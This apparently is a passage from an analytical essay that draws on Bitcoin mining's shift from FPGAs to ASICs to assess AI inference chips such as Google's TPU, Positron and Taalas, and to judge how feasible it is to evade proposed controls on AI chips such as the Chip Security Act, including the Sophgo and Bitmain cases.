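Google began discussing the use of GPUs, FPGAs or custom chips in 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run on its spare computers at almost no cost. In 2013, it estimated that it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It started an urgent project to build a chip for running trained neural networks, known as inference, and bought ordinary GPUs for training.

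Google designed, built and installed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months, about twice as long as ASICMiner took for a much simpler chip. Unlike any Bitcoin miner in 2011, Google had enough work of its own to justify the chip, so it didn't have to raise money from customers or convince anyone that a market existed.

The project began with FPGAs. The team dropped them because they were slower than GPUs, while a custom chip could match or outperform a GPU while using much less power. Microsoft's Catapult project, by contrast, put FPGAs into data centres in 2015, partly to save power and partly because GPUs might not handle tasks that needed quick replies. Microsoft could also use the same FPGAs for search, compression and networking.

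The table compares the two companies' chips with one of the two processors on a K80 card. All three used 28 nm processes. The arithmetic speeds are peak values calculated from the number of multipliers and the clock speed.

| | Catapult FPGA | Nvidia K80 (one processor) | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add units | 3,926 (18-bit) | 2,496 (32-bit) | 65,536 (8-bit) |
| Clock speed (MHz) | 200 | 560 | 700 |
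| Multiply-adds per second (trillions) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 46 |
| On-chip memory (MiB) | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 11 | 160 | 34 |
| Power in use (W) | 25 | 98 | 40 |

The TPU could do 58 times as many multiply-adds per second as the FPGA, but could read only three times as much data from memory. Some of its lead in arithmetic came from using numbers with fewer bits. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number's width, so with equally wide numbers the lead might have been about 11-fold. FPGAs contain ready-made multipliers, which helped little with SHA-256 but suit neural networks well.

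Limited memory bandwidth narrowed the TPU's lead further. One of Google's networks did 200 multiply-adds for each byte of weights it fetched, so with 34 GB/s of bandwidth, the TPU could do at most 6.8 trillion multiply-adds per second on it, or 15% of its peak. That is about nine times the FPGA's peak, down from 58 times. Bandwidth limited four of the six networks in this way.

The TPU's lead was larger on convolutional networks, which reuse each weight many times. Catapult ran such networks 2.3 times as fast as a 16-core server, and the TPU ran Google's own convolutional networks 40 to 70 times as fast as a somewhat better server. This suggests that the TPU was at least 17 times as fast as Catapult, though Jouppi and colleagues warn that the two results are not directly comparable.

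The TPU was also easier to program than Microsoft's FPGAs. Developers described a network for the TPU in 100 to 1,500 lines of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, while getting the best performance from the FPGAs took long programs in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. The TPU is an ASIC, but it follows about a dozen kinds of instruction, whereas a Bitcoin mining chip performs one fixed function. The TPU's control circuits take up only 2% of the chip. Google got most of the benefit of specialisation and could still run different networks on the same chip.

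In 2017, Microsoft presented Brainwave, a system for running neural networks on its FPGAs. It announced a custom AI chip called Maia in November 2023, about eight years after the first Catapult FPGAs went into its data centres. By comparison, Bitcoin miners took 20 months to go from public FPGA code to the first ASIC machine.

### Language models on FPGAs

Positron, founded around 2023, is following the miners' path from FPGAs to custom chips more closely. It sells an FPGA-based server called Atlas and is designing a custom chip to replace it. Peddie, in *Positron jumps up to the big-league investment circle*, describes Atlas as designed for transformers and built from Intel's Agilex 7 FPGAs. These FPGAs have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and expensive kind that AI GPUs also use.

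This memory is the main reason an FPGA can compete. According to a July 2025 press release on Business Wire, Atlas uses 93% of its theoretical memory bandwidth, compared with 10 to 30% for typical GPU systems. If so, an FPGA with a third of a GPU's theoretical bandwidth could deliver weights just as fast. But the GPU range is Positron's own figure, and the share a GPU actually uses depends on its software and the model it runs.

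Two results suggest that Atlas can beat GPUs at some tasks. Jump Trading, which later invested in Positron, found that Atlas responded in about a third of the time taken by a comparable Nvidia H100 system. In the press release, a venture capitalist says Positron delivers three times as many tokens per watt as existing GPUs. Both results omit the model, number format and batch size, so they are weak evidence about language models in general. A trading firm needs each answer quickly and probably uses small batches, which suit Atlas. With large batches, a GPU could use far more of its arithmetic capacity.

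Positron's custom chip is late. eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI* reported that the company planned to bring it to market in 2026, replacing the eight FPGAs in its existing system, Atlas, to cut cost and power. By February 2026, Positron expected tape-out near the end of the year and samples in early 2027. In September, it told investors that production would start in the second half of 2027. CNA reported that the company was installing more than 50 racks of Atlas at Oracle's cloud service. Atlas will have been on sale for at least two years before the custom chip replaces it, slightly longer than FPGAs were used in Bitcoin mining before ASICs replaced them.

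Asimov replaces HBM with LPDDR5X, a cheaper but slower memory used mainly in smartphones. This gives each chip up to 2.3 trillion bytes of memory. Positron claims five times as many tokens per dollar and per watt as Nvidia's Rubin GPU. Based on simulations, it also claims up to 26 times as many tokens per dollar as an Nvidia GB300 system, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*. Such predictions can be wrong. Butterfly Labs' first mining ASIC, a far simpler chip than Asimov, used several times as much power as the company had predicted.

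Asimov will still be partly programmable, with CPU cores for work that its specialised circuits do badly. Deutscher calls this a "programmable escape hatch". Positron also plans to keep making FPGAs. Each new design will appear first on FPGAs, so that customers can try it, and then as an ASIC. Positron expects to need FPGAs for every generation, whereas Bitcoin miners needed them only once because their computation never changed.

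### A model wired into a chip

The Toronto start-up Taalas has made the AI chip most like a mining ASIC. Its first chip, HC1, has the 8 billion weights of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits, so it doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory.

In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, reports 17,000 tokens per second for each user. To match that speed, a conventional chip that stored each weight in only three bits would have to read at least 51 trillion bytes per second, about 18 times Asimov's planned bandwidth. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports Taalas's claim that its chip is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 GPU and uses a tenth of the power.

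HC1's 73-fold lead is in speed per user. A GPU serves many users at once, so the gap in total output is smaller. Cost per token is a better comparison. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives 0.75 cents per million tokens for HC1 and 20 to 49 cents for GPUs. The article calls this 10 times cheaper, but its figures work out to 27 to 65 times. HC1 stores its weights in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that its answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU.

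To keep up with new models, Taalas makes most of each chip in advance and customises only the last part. CNA's *Chip startup Taalas raises $169 million to help build AI chips* reports that two of the chip's roughly 100 layers depend on the model. TSMC can finish a chip for a new model in about two months, compared with about six months for an Nvidia Blackwell processor. Customers can still adjust how much text the model considers at once and add small sets of extra weights to adapt it to a task. Taalas's method resembles the structured ASICs that LargeCoin planned for Bitcoin in 2012.

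Even so, a finished chip can run only one basic model. HC1 runs Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, about 19 months before Taalas announced the chip, and Bajic conceded that the model was no longer a leading one. A Taalas chip can lose its value because customers want a better model, even if no other hardware runs the old one as cheaply. Bitcoin ASICs instead lost value because the mining difficulty rose, although they could still mine.

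Chip size is another constraint. HC1 covers 815 square millimetres, close to the largest single chip that a factory can normally print. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips that communicate with each other. Taalas planned to put a leading model on its second-generation hardware by the winter of 2026. In August, SiliconANGLE described that generation as aimed at models of about 20 billion weights. Both could be true if Taalas splits larger models across chips, as Financial Express says it intends to.

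AMD agreed to buy Taalas that month and completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its Instinct GPUs, as DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* also reports.

### What an AI chip costs to develop

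In 2017, Khazraee and colleagues estimated the NRE of a chip for running neural networks. The table compares this estimate with the cost of their mining chip on the same process. The last column compares the total cost of ownership for the same amount of work on an Nvidia K20X GPU and on the AI chip.

| Process node | AI chip NRE ($ million) | Compared with a mining chip | GPU cost ÷ AI chip cost |
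|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 3.3 | 1.8 times | 175 |
| 28 nm | 4.3 | 1.6 times | 397 |
| 16 nm | 8.6 | 1.3 times | 989 |

The AI chip needs about 30 months of one engineer's time for its initial design and testing, compared with nine and a half for the mining chip. It also needs fast links to other chips, and licensing the circuits for one common type of link cost about $500,000 on a 40 nm process. Chips made on processes older than 40 nm were too slow to respond to users within the required time, so AI designers couldn't start with a cheap chip as ASICMiner did. The cheapest AI chip in the model costs nearly six times as much to develop as the cheapest mining chip.

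The savings in the last column are probably too optimistic for AI in general, because they rely on a research design that keeps all its weights on the chips and that nobody had manufactured. Simulated on a 28 nm process, the design used about 1/116 as much energy as the K20X for the same work. Google's real 28 nm chip did 29 times as much work per watt as a K80 processor.

Development now costs more. Taalas, with a team of 24, spent $30 million to bring its 6 nm chip to market. That is 3.5 times Khazraee and colleagues' estimate for 16 nm, though it includes the company's other expenses. A chip that can run many models probably costs more still. Positron had spent about $38 million by February 2026, before finishing Asimov's design. It raised another $875 million in September, but that money will also pay for production.

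Under the two-for-two rule, a chip that costs $30 million to develop and halves the cost of a computation pays for itself in a year if the computation already costs $60 million a year. The largest AI companies spend much more than that to run their models, so development cost alone can't explain why GPUs are still used for AI but no longer for mining Bitcoin.

### Why GPUs kept their place

GPU makers changed their chips to suit AI, but nobody added SHA-256 circuits to graphics cards to win back Bitcoin miners. The first TPU's 29-fold lead in work per watt was close to the first Avalon's 32-fold to 45-fold energy advantage over a graphics card. Nvidia soon sold the P40, a GPU that could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. Measured by peak speed and rated power, the TPU's lead per watt was about 66-fold over a K80 processor and only 6.5-fold over the P40. Part of this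 improvement came from the P40's newer manufacturing process, and the P40's peak speed may overstate what it could have done within Google's strict response-time limits.

Nvidia had good reason to adapt, because AI customers were worth far more to it than miners had been, and circuits for matrix multiplication are useful for many networks. Developers had also written much of their software for GPUs. Jouppi and colleagues had to make the TPU's software compatible with programs written for CPUs and GPUs, and Positron advertises that Atlas runs existing models without changes. By contrast, a mining-chip maker only had to write a driver for a program like cgminer.

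Owners of older AI chips are also under less pressure to replace them, because they don't share a fixed payout as miners did. Competitors with cheaper chips may force a company with older GPUs to lower its prices, but it can keep running them as long as customers pay more than the electricity costs.

In September 2026, CNA was still describing makers of specialised processors as challengers to "Nvidia's dominance". Peddie had counted 143 suppliers of AI processors early that year, including 101 start-ups that had raised more than $28 billion. Far fewer companies tried to build Bitcoin ASICs, but their chips replaced GPUs in Bitcoin mining entirely.

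Specialised chips may still take over much of the work of running AI models. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a maker of inference chips, for a reported $20 billion, and in March 2026 it presented a chip based on that technology. With AMD's purchase of Taalas, two GPU makers are now preparing to sell specialised chips alongside their GPUs. If customers move to those chips, the shift will look more like the one in Bitcoin mining, though Nvidia and AMD may still be selling the hardware.

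The mining result carries over best to inference with a widely used model that stays the same for a year or more. In that case, a chip like HC1 can have a large cost advantage that would be hard for a general-purpose FPGA to match. Programmable chips are at much less of a disadvantage where models change often or memory is the bottleneck. Training resembles mining even less, because the weights change at every step and can't be wired into the chip in advance, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. Google's first TPU, Positron's Atlas and Taalas's HC1 were all built for inference. Google's later TPUs can also train models, but they are programmable.

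## What the mining record implies for evading controls on AI chips

If AI chips had controls that reported or limited their use, a developer might try to evade the controls by running the same computation on FPGAs. The maker of an FPGA can't know which circuit a buyer will load onto it, so a control designed for AI chips would be hard to build into an FPGA. How much this matters depends on what the FPGAs would cost, how long they would take to set up, and whether a regulator would notice.

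### The controls now before Congress

The on-chip control closest to becoming US law concerns location. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. A House committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final package, which Congress still has to pass. The version introduced in the Senate also had a second stage,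 summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Within a year, officials would study tamper prevention and workload verification (checks on what a chip has been computing), and they could make such mechanisms compulsory within another two years.

One way to verify location is to time a message. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. Signals have a top speed, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

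maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration of this location method on Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

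The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, argues that location checks need little technical change because chips already report their temperature and power use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that attackers could exploit the added mechanism. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Eastland reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its software for tracking processors.

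FPGAs matter little to a rule about location alone, because a company that keeps its chips where they are allowed has nothing to evade. They would matter more if Congress later required workload verification or limits on use. Even then, some FPGAs might carry the controls too. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the bill applies to export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090. Category 3A090 explicitly includes field-programmable chips powerful enough to meet its thresholds. The worry therefore concerns the less powerful FPGAs that remain outside the rules.

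### Why the speed of the switch is the wrong measure

Bitcoin's history seems at first to suggest that few people would use programmable chips to get around a control, because miners had reason to abandon theirs soon after ASICs arrived. The first Avalon cost about a thirty-sixth as much per GH/s as an FPGA miner and used about a fifth of the energy. A year after it shipped, good FPGA boards no longer earned enough to pay for their electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

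FPGA owners stopped mining because other miners had switched to ASICs. The FPGA boards used no more electricity in 2014 than in 2012, but ASICs had taken most of the fixed payout that miners share. A miner has to keep up with the best hardware in the world, whereas someone evading controls on AI chips can use less efficient hardware if they can afford to buy and run it. The cost ratio between FPGAs and specialised chips is therefore more relevant to AI controls than the one year it took ASICs to push FPGAs out of mining.

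Some evaders would face competitive pressure more like a miner's. A company selling access to an AI model has to match rivals' prices, and a government that wants the best model in the world can't fall far behind. For them, a higher cost per computation means a weaker or later model. A group that wants one particular model for its own use is under less pressure, because it could pay ten times the normal cost once and still get what it wanted.

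The cost ratio in mining is also a poor guide to the ratio in AI. FPGAs are better suited to neural networks than to hashing, and where memory was the limit, Google's first TPU could do only about nine times as much arithmetic as Microsoft's FPGA. That comparison applies to running trained models. The penalty for training a large model on FPGAs is much less certain and could be far higher, because chips have to exchange results constantly during training.

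### A $10 million computation

Suppose a computation costs $10 million on controlled chips. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour, including its share of the building and electricity, $10 million buys 5 million hours, or about 2,300 accelerators running for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use 7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and draw about 3 megawatts. The prices and power figures are round assumptions.

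The table shows the same computation on less suitable hardware. It assumes that energy use rises by the same factor as cost.

| Penalty | Total cost ($ million) | Energy (GWh) | Power if it takes 90 days (MW) | Power if it takes a year (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 5 times | 50 | 35 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 times | 100 | 70 | 32 | 8 |
| 40 times | 400 | 280 | 130 | 32 |

A fivefold penalty would stop most criminal groups and small companies, but not a government or a large technology company. A fortyfold penalty would deter many more, although the resulting $400 million is less than half of what Positron raised from investors in September 2026. Any given penalty is a stronger deterrent for larger computations. A training run that costs $1 billion on controlled chips would cost $5 billion even at the lowest penalty in the table, and few organisations could pay that.

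Cost and energy use need not rise by the same factor. In mining, the ratio was 36 for cost and 5 for energy. If the ratios were similar for AI, the computation would cost nearly $400 million but draw only 16 megawatts over 90 days, so cost would be a much bigger obstacle than power.

The opposite case is less reassuring. Suppose a substitute used 40 times as much energy but cost no more in other ways. Bitcoin miners reported a median electricity price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the University of Cambridge's survey. At that price, electricity accounts for only about $315,000 of the original $10 million, so the substitute would raise the total to about $22 million, plus the cost of larger buildings and more cooling. An evader could afford this, and the main drawback would be the power demand of 130 megawatts.

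Someone willing to accept these penalties would also consider other ways around the rules. CSIS reports that Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets. A smuggled GPU is a better deal than an FPGA with a fivefold penalty as long as it sells for less than five times the normal price. FPGAs would become attractive only after regulators had closed the cheaper routes, which tracking the location of chips is meant to help them do.

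### The hardware that won was custom

The shift from FPGAs to ASICs also weakens the reassuring reading. Miners replaced FPGAs with chips that small teams had designed for a few hundred thousand dollars on old manufacturing processes. ASICMiner began mining seven and a half months after it was founded. Someone avoiding a control on AI chips might likewise skip FPGAs and order a chip without the control.

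The choice between the two depends on the size of the job. Using the same kind of penalty as in the table, a custom chip costs less than FPGAs when:

FPGA penalty > custom chip's penalty + (development cost ÷ cost of the job on controlled chips)

Taalas spent $30 million bringing its first AI chip to market. If a similar sum bought a chip that cost three times as much to run as the controlled ones, a job that cost $10 million on controlled chips would cost $60 million on the custom chip, including development. FPGAs would be cheaper if they cost five times as much to run as controlled chips, but not if they cost ten times as much. For a $1 billion job, development would raise the custom chip's total only from 3 to 3.03 times the cost on controlled chips, so it would be cheaper than FPGAs even if they were only slightly more expensive to run. FPGAs make most sense for small jobs, while the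 controls under discussion are mainly a response to large ones. A regulator worried about the largest training runs should therefore worry more about unregistered custom chips than about FPGAs.

An AI accelerator, however, is much harder to make than a mining chip. It needs fast access to a large model's weights, links to other chips, and software that can run current models, none of which ASICMiner had to provide. Google had far more money than ASICMiner but took about twice as long to get its first TPU into use, and that chip could only run networks that had already been trained.

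The first mining ASICs also had weaker competition. Graphics cards had no circuits for SHA-256, so even a 130 nm chip could beat them easily. But Nvidia's GPUs already have circuits for multiplying matrices, so a custom AI chip made on an old process would have no comparable design advantage to make up for its outdated transistors.

Later mining machines give a rough idea of how much more energy a chip made on an old process would use for the same work. Khazraee and colleagues' simulated 28 nm mining server used 0.45 watts per GH/s, while the machines in use in June 2024 averaged 0.028. Both used fixed circuits for the same task, so the 16-fold difference comes mostly from newer manufacturing. A 28 nm AI chip would probably trail the newest accelerators by less than this on tasks limited by memory, because memory has improved more slowly than logic. The cheap processes that the first mining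 teams used would be much worse. ASICMiner's 130 nm chip used about 7.6 watts per GH/s, roughly 270 times as much as the 2024 machines and far more than the largest penalty in the table.

A leading process would avoid that penalty, but few factories offer one. CSIS says TSMC made more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips as of 2023. A team of 24 at Taalas produced an AI chip on a 6 nm process, although it runs only one small model and can't train anything. Small teams can therefore produce some AI chips, as they did mining chips, but they mostly can't rely on old processes as Bitcoin mining did.

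### A mining company's move into AI chips

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, is the closest real case to the one that worries regulators. Its founder, Micree Zhan, also co-founded Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines. Sophgo is a Bitmain affiliate and applied Bitmain's chip design experience to AI.

On 16 January 2025 the US placed Sophgo on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, added 16 companies, most of whose names include Sophgo or its Chinese brand names. The bureau said the companies contributed to advanced computing chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, supplied Chinese public security agencies, and might divert goods to the telecommunications company Huawei. Suppliers now need a licence to sell these companies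 anything subject to US export rules, including some goods made abroad, and the bureau will normally refuse it.

The concern about Huawei arose because Sophgo had allegedly ordered chips from TSMC that matched one found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to Entity List*. US restrictions should already have kept Huawei from buying such chips. Sophgo has denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies.

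If the allegations are true, the evasion involved an ordinary order for custom chips on a modern process, placed in another company's name. It didn't require FPGAs or a cheap, outdated factory. One case can't show which route is most common, and this one involved restrictions on who could buy chips, not controls inside the chips. But it supports the view that custom silicon is the more serious way around a rule.

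### What a regulator could see

An FPGA project on the scale of the $10 million example would require buying a very large number of chips. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, roughly seven times as much as Xilinx's Alveo U280, an FPGA card with unusually fast memory. Matching the memory bandwidth of 2,300 H100s would take about 17,000 of these cards, and matching their speed on work limited by arithmetic would probably take more. AMD, which now owns Xilinx, and Altera make most of the world's large FPGAs, so their sales records would be a good place to look for an order of that size.

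To detect FPGA purchases meant to evade controls on AI chips, regulators would need access to manufacturers' and distributors' records, and they would have to separate suspicious orders from the many legitimate ones for telecoms, aerospace and trading. Nobody monitored miners' purchases this way, which is one reason FPGAs' share of Bitcoin's hash rate is still unknown.

Factory orders for custom chips are easier to watch because fewer companies can fill them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* explains that a rule that took effect in January 2025 was partly meant to help chip factories and packaging companies comply with US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would also reserve certain licence exceptions for transactions involving chip designers that it had approved or authorised. The rule gives factories a reason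 to find out who a design is really for. But in Huawei's case, the alleged front companies got past this kind of check, and the matching chip was found in a finished product after TSMC had made it.

Power use is harder to hide than an order for chips, but it doesn't show what a building is computing. A load of 130 megawatts is less than 1% of the power that Bitcoin mining uses, based on the University of Cambridge's estimate of 138 terawatt-hours a year. A regulator who saw only the electricity meter would have to rule out many lawful explanations.

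Malaysia's campaign against illegal mining shows how much computing can escape attention for a while. Between 2022 and May 2026, the authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids, or only about 25 per raid, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). If each machine drew 1,323 watts, Taylor's figure for Bitmain's Antminer S9, together they would have drawn about 100 megawatts, close to the 40-times example. The energy ministry linked losses of about $1.1 billion over five years to some 14,000 illegal sites.

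Illegal mining in Malaysia is a poor model for secret AI training for two reasons. Miners can spread their machines over thousands of buildings because each hashing attempt is independent, while the chips training a large model normally need fast connections to each other. A 16-megawatt training site would be far larger than the average site in those raids. On the other hand, the Malaysian authorities were looking for stolen electricity, and an operator who paid the bills would not cause the losses that led them to the miners.

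Public announcements were the best evidence about mining chips in 2012, but a secret AI project would not make any. ASICMiner, Avalon and Butterfly Labs publicised their plans because they needed money from shareholders or customers, so anyone reading the forums could follow them for months before the first machine arrived. A government or a rich company could pay for a chip with its own money and not tell anyone.

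Some chip projects did stay out of public view. Taylor mentions evidence that a company called 21 Inc had a 22 nm mining chip around December 2013, but says that it guarded the details closely. Google was using its TPU in 2015 but didn't announce it until 2016. Keeping a chip in-house also saves time. Taylor explains that mining companies that ran their own chips got them working sooner because they did not have to package, troubleshoot and ship a product for customers.

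Even Monero's hidden ASICs left traces that analysts could find in a public blockchain. An AI computation leaves no such record, so outsiders may have nothing to analyse unless its owner releases the model or sells access to it.

### Few makers and a remote shutdown feature

Controls on custom chips would be easier to enforce if only a few companies made the chips, as in mining today. In the survey behind the University of Cambridge's 2025 report, three manufacturers (Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan) had more than 99% of the market, and Bitmain alone had 82%. The survey covered 49 firms with nearly half of Bitcoin's hash rate, mostly in North America, so the worldwide shares could differ somewhat. Senator Elizabeth Warren put Bitmain's share at 90% in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

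A government could reach nearly every new mining machine by regulating the three companies that dominate production. A maker, or the government of the country it operates in, could also use its control over supply for its own purposes. In 2018, Monero's developers gave this as a reason to resist ASICs, warning of compulsory kill-switches.

Some of Bitmain's mining machines had a remote shutdown feature in 2017. That April, an anonymous website disclosed that the firmware of several Antminer models contacted a server controlled by Bitmain every few minutes and sent the machine's serial number and network addresses. If the server returned a particular response, the machine would stop mining. The website named the feature Antbleed and estimated that it could affect up to 70% of the world's mining equipment. Bitmain said it had meant to let owners shut down stolen machines but had never finished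 the feature. It then released firmware without it.

Antbleed worked like a crude on-chip control, though it was part of the machine's software, not the mining chip. It gives some support to both sides of the argument about the Chip Security Act. Bitmain used a small piece of code to put remote reporting and shutdown into a large share of the industry's machines, which suggests that such controls need not be expensive. But the machines did not check that the server's reply came from Bitmain, so anyone who took over the server's address could have shut them down. Opponents of on-chip location checks fear this kind of weakness.

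A firmware control also lasts only until the owner installs firmware that lacks it. In the University of Cambridge's survey, manufacturers' own firmware had 44% of the market, and the rest came from independent suppliers or was written by miners themselves. Miners have a strong reason to change firmware because better settings can raise their income, but AI companies may have less reason to. Even so, a control that has to work against the owner's wishes would need protection in the chip itself, which is why the study in the Senate bill covers tamper prevention.

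In November 2025 Bloomberg reported on Operation Red Sunset, an inquiry into Bitmain's machines led by the US Department of Homeland Security. Investigators wanted to know whether someone could control the machines remotely to spy or to damage the power grid, according to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Homeland Security thinks Chinese firm's Bitcoin mining chips could be used for espionage* reports that investigators intercepted imported machines, took them apart and tested the chips and code. Bitmain called the claim that it could control machines remotely "unequivocally false" and said it knew of no investigation.

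In her letter, dated 26 March 2026, Warren cited a later Bloomberg report that the inquiry had continued at least into the first months of President Trump's second term and had led to discussions in the National Security Council. She asked the Commerce Department what further action it would take over possible security risks from Bitmain, and what it had done to insulate its national security decisions from firms with business ties to the Trump family. Trump's son Eric co-founded American Bitcoin, a mining firm that gets machines from Bitmain. Warren quoted a Senate Intelligence Committee warning that Bitmain's facilities could help China collect intelligence, but cited no finding that anyone had used the machines for spying or sabotage.

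Four days later, Senators Cassidy and Lummis proposed a more limited response, the Mined in America Act. It would create a voluntary certificate for mining sites and require certified sites to phase out machines from companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Senator Cassidy's office (2026). Bitmain supplies more than four fifths of the market and its two main competitors are also from China, so certified miners would have very few other machines to buy.
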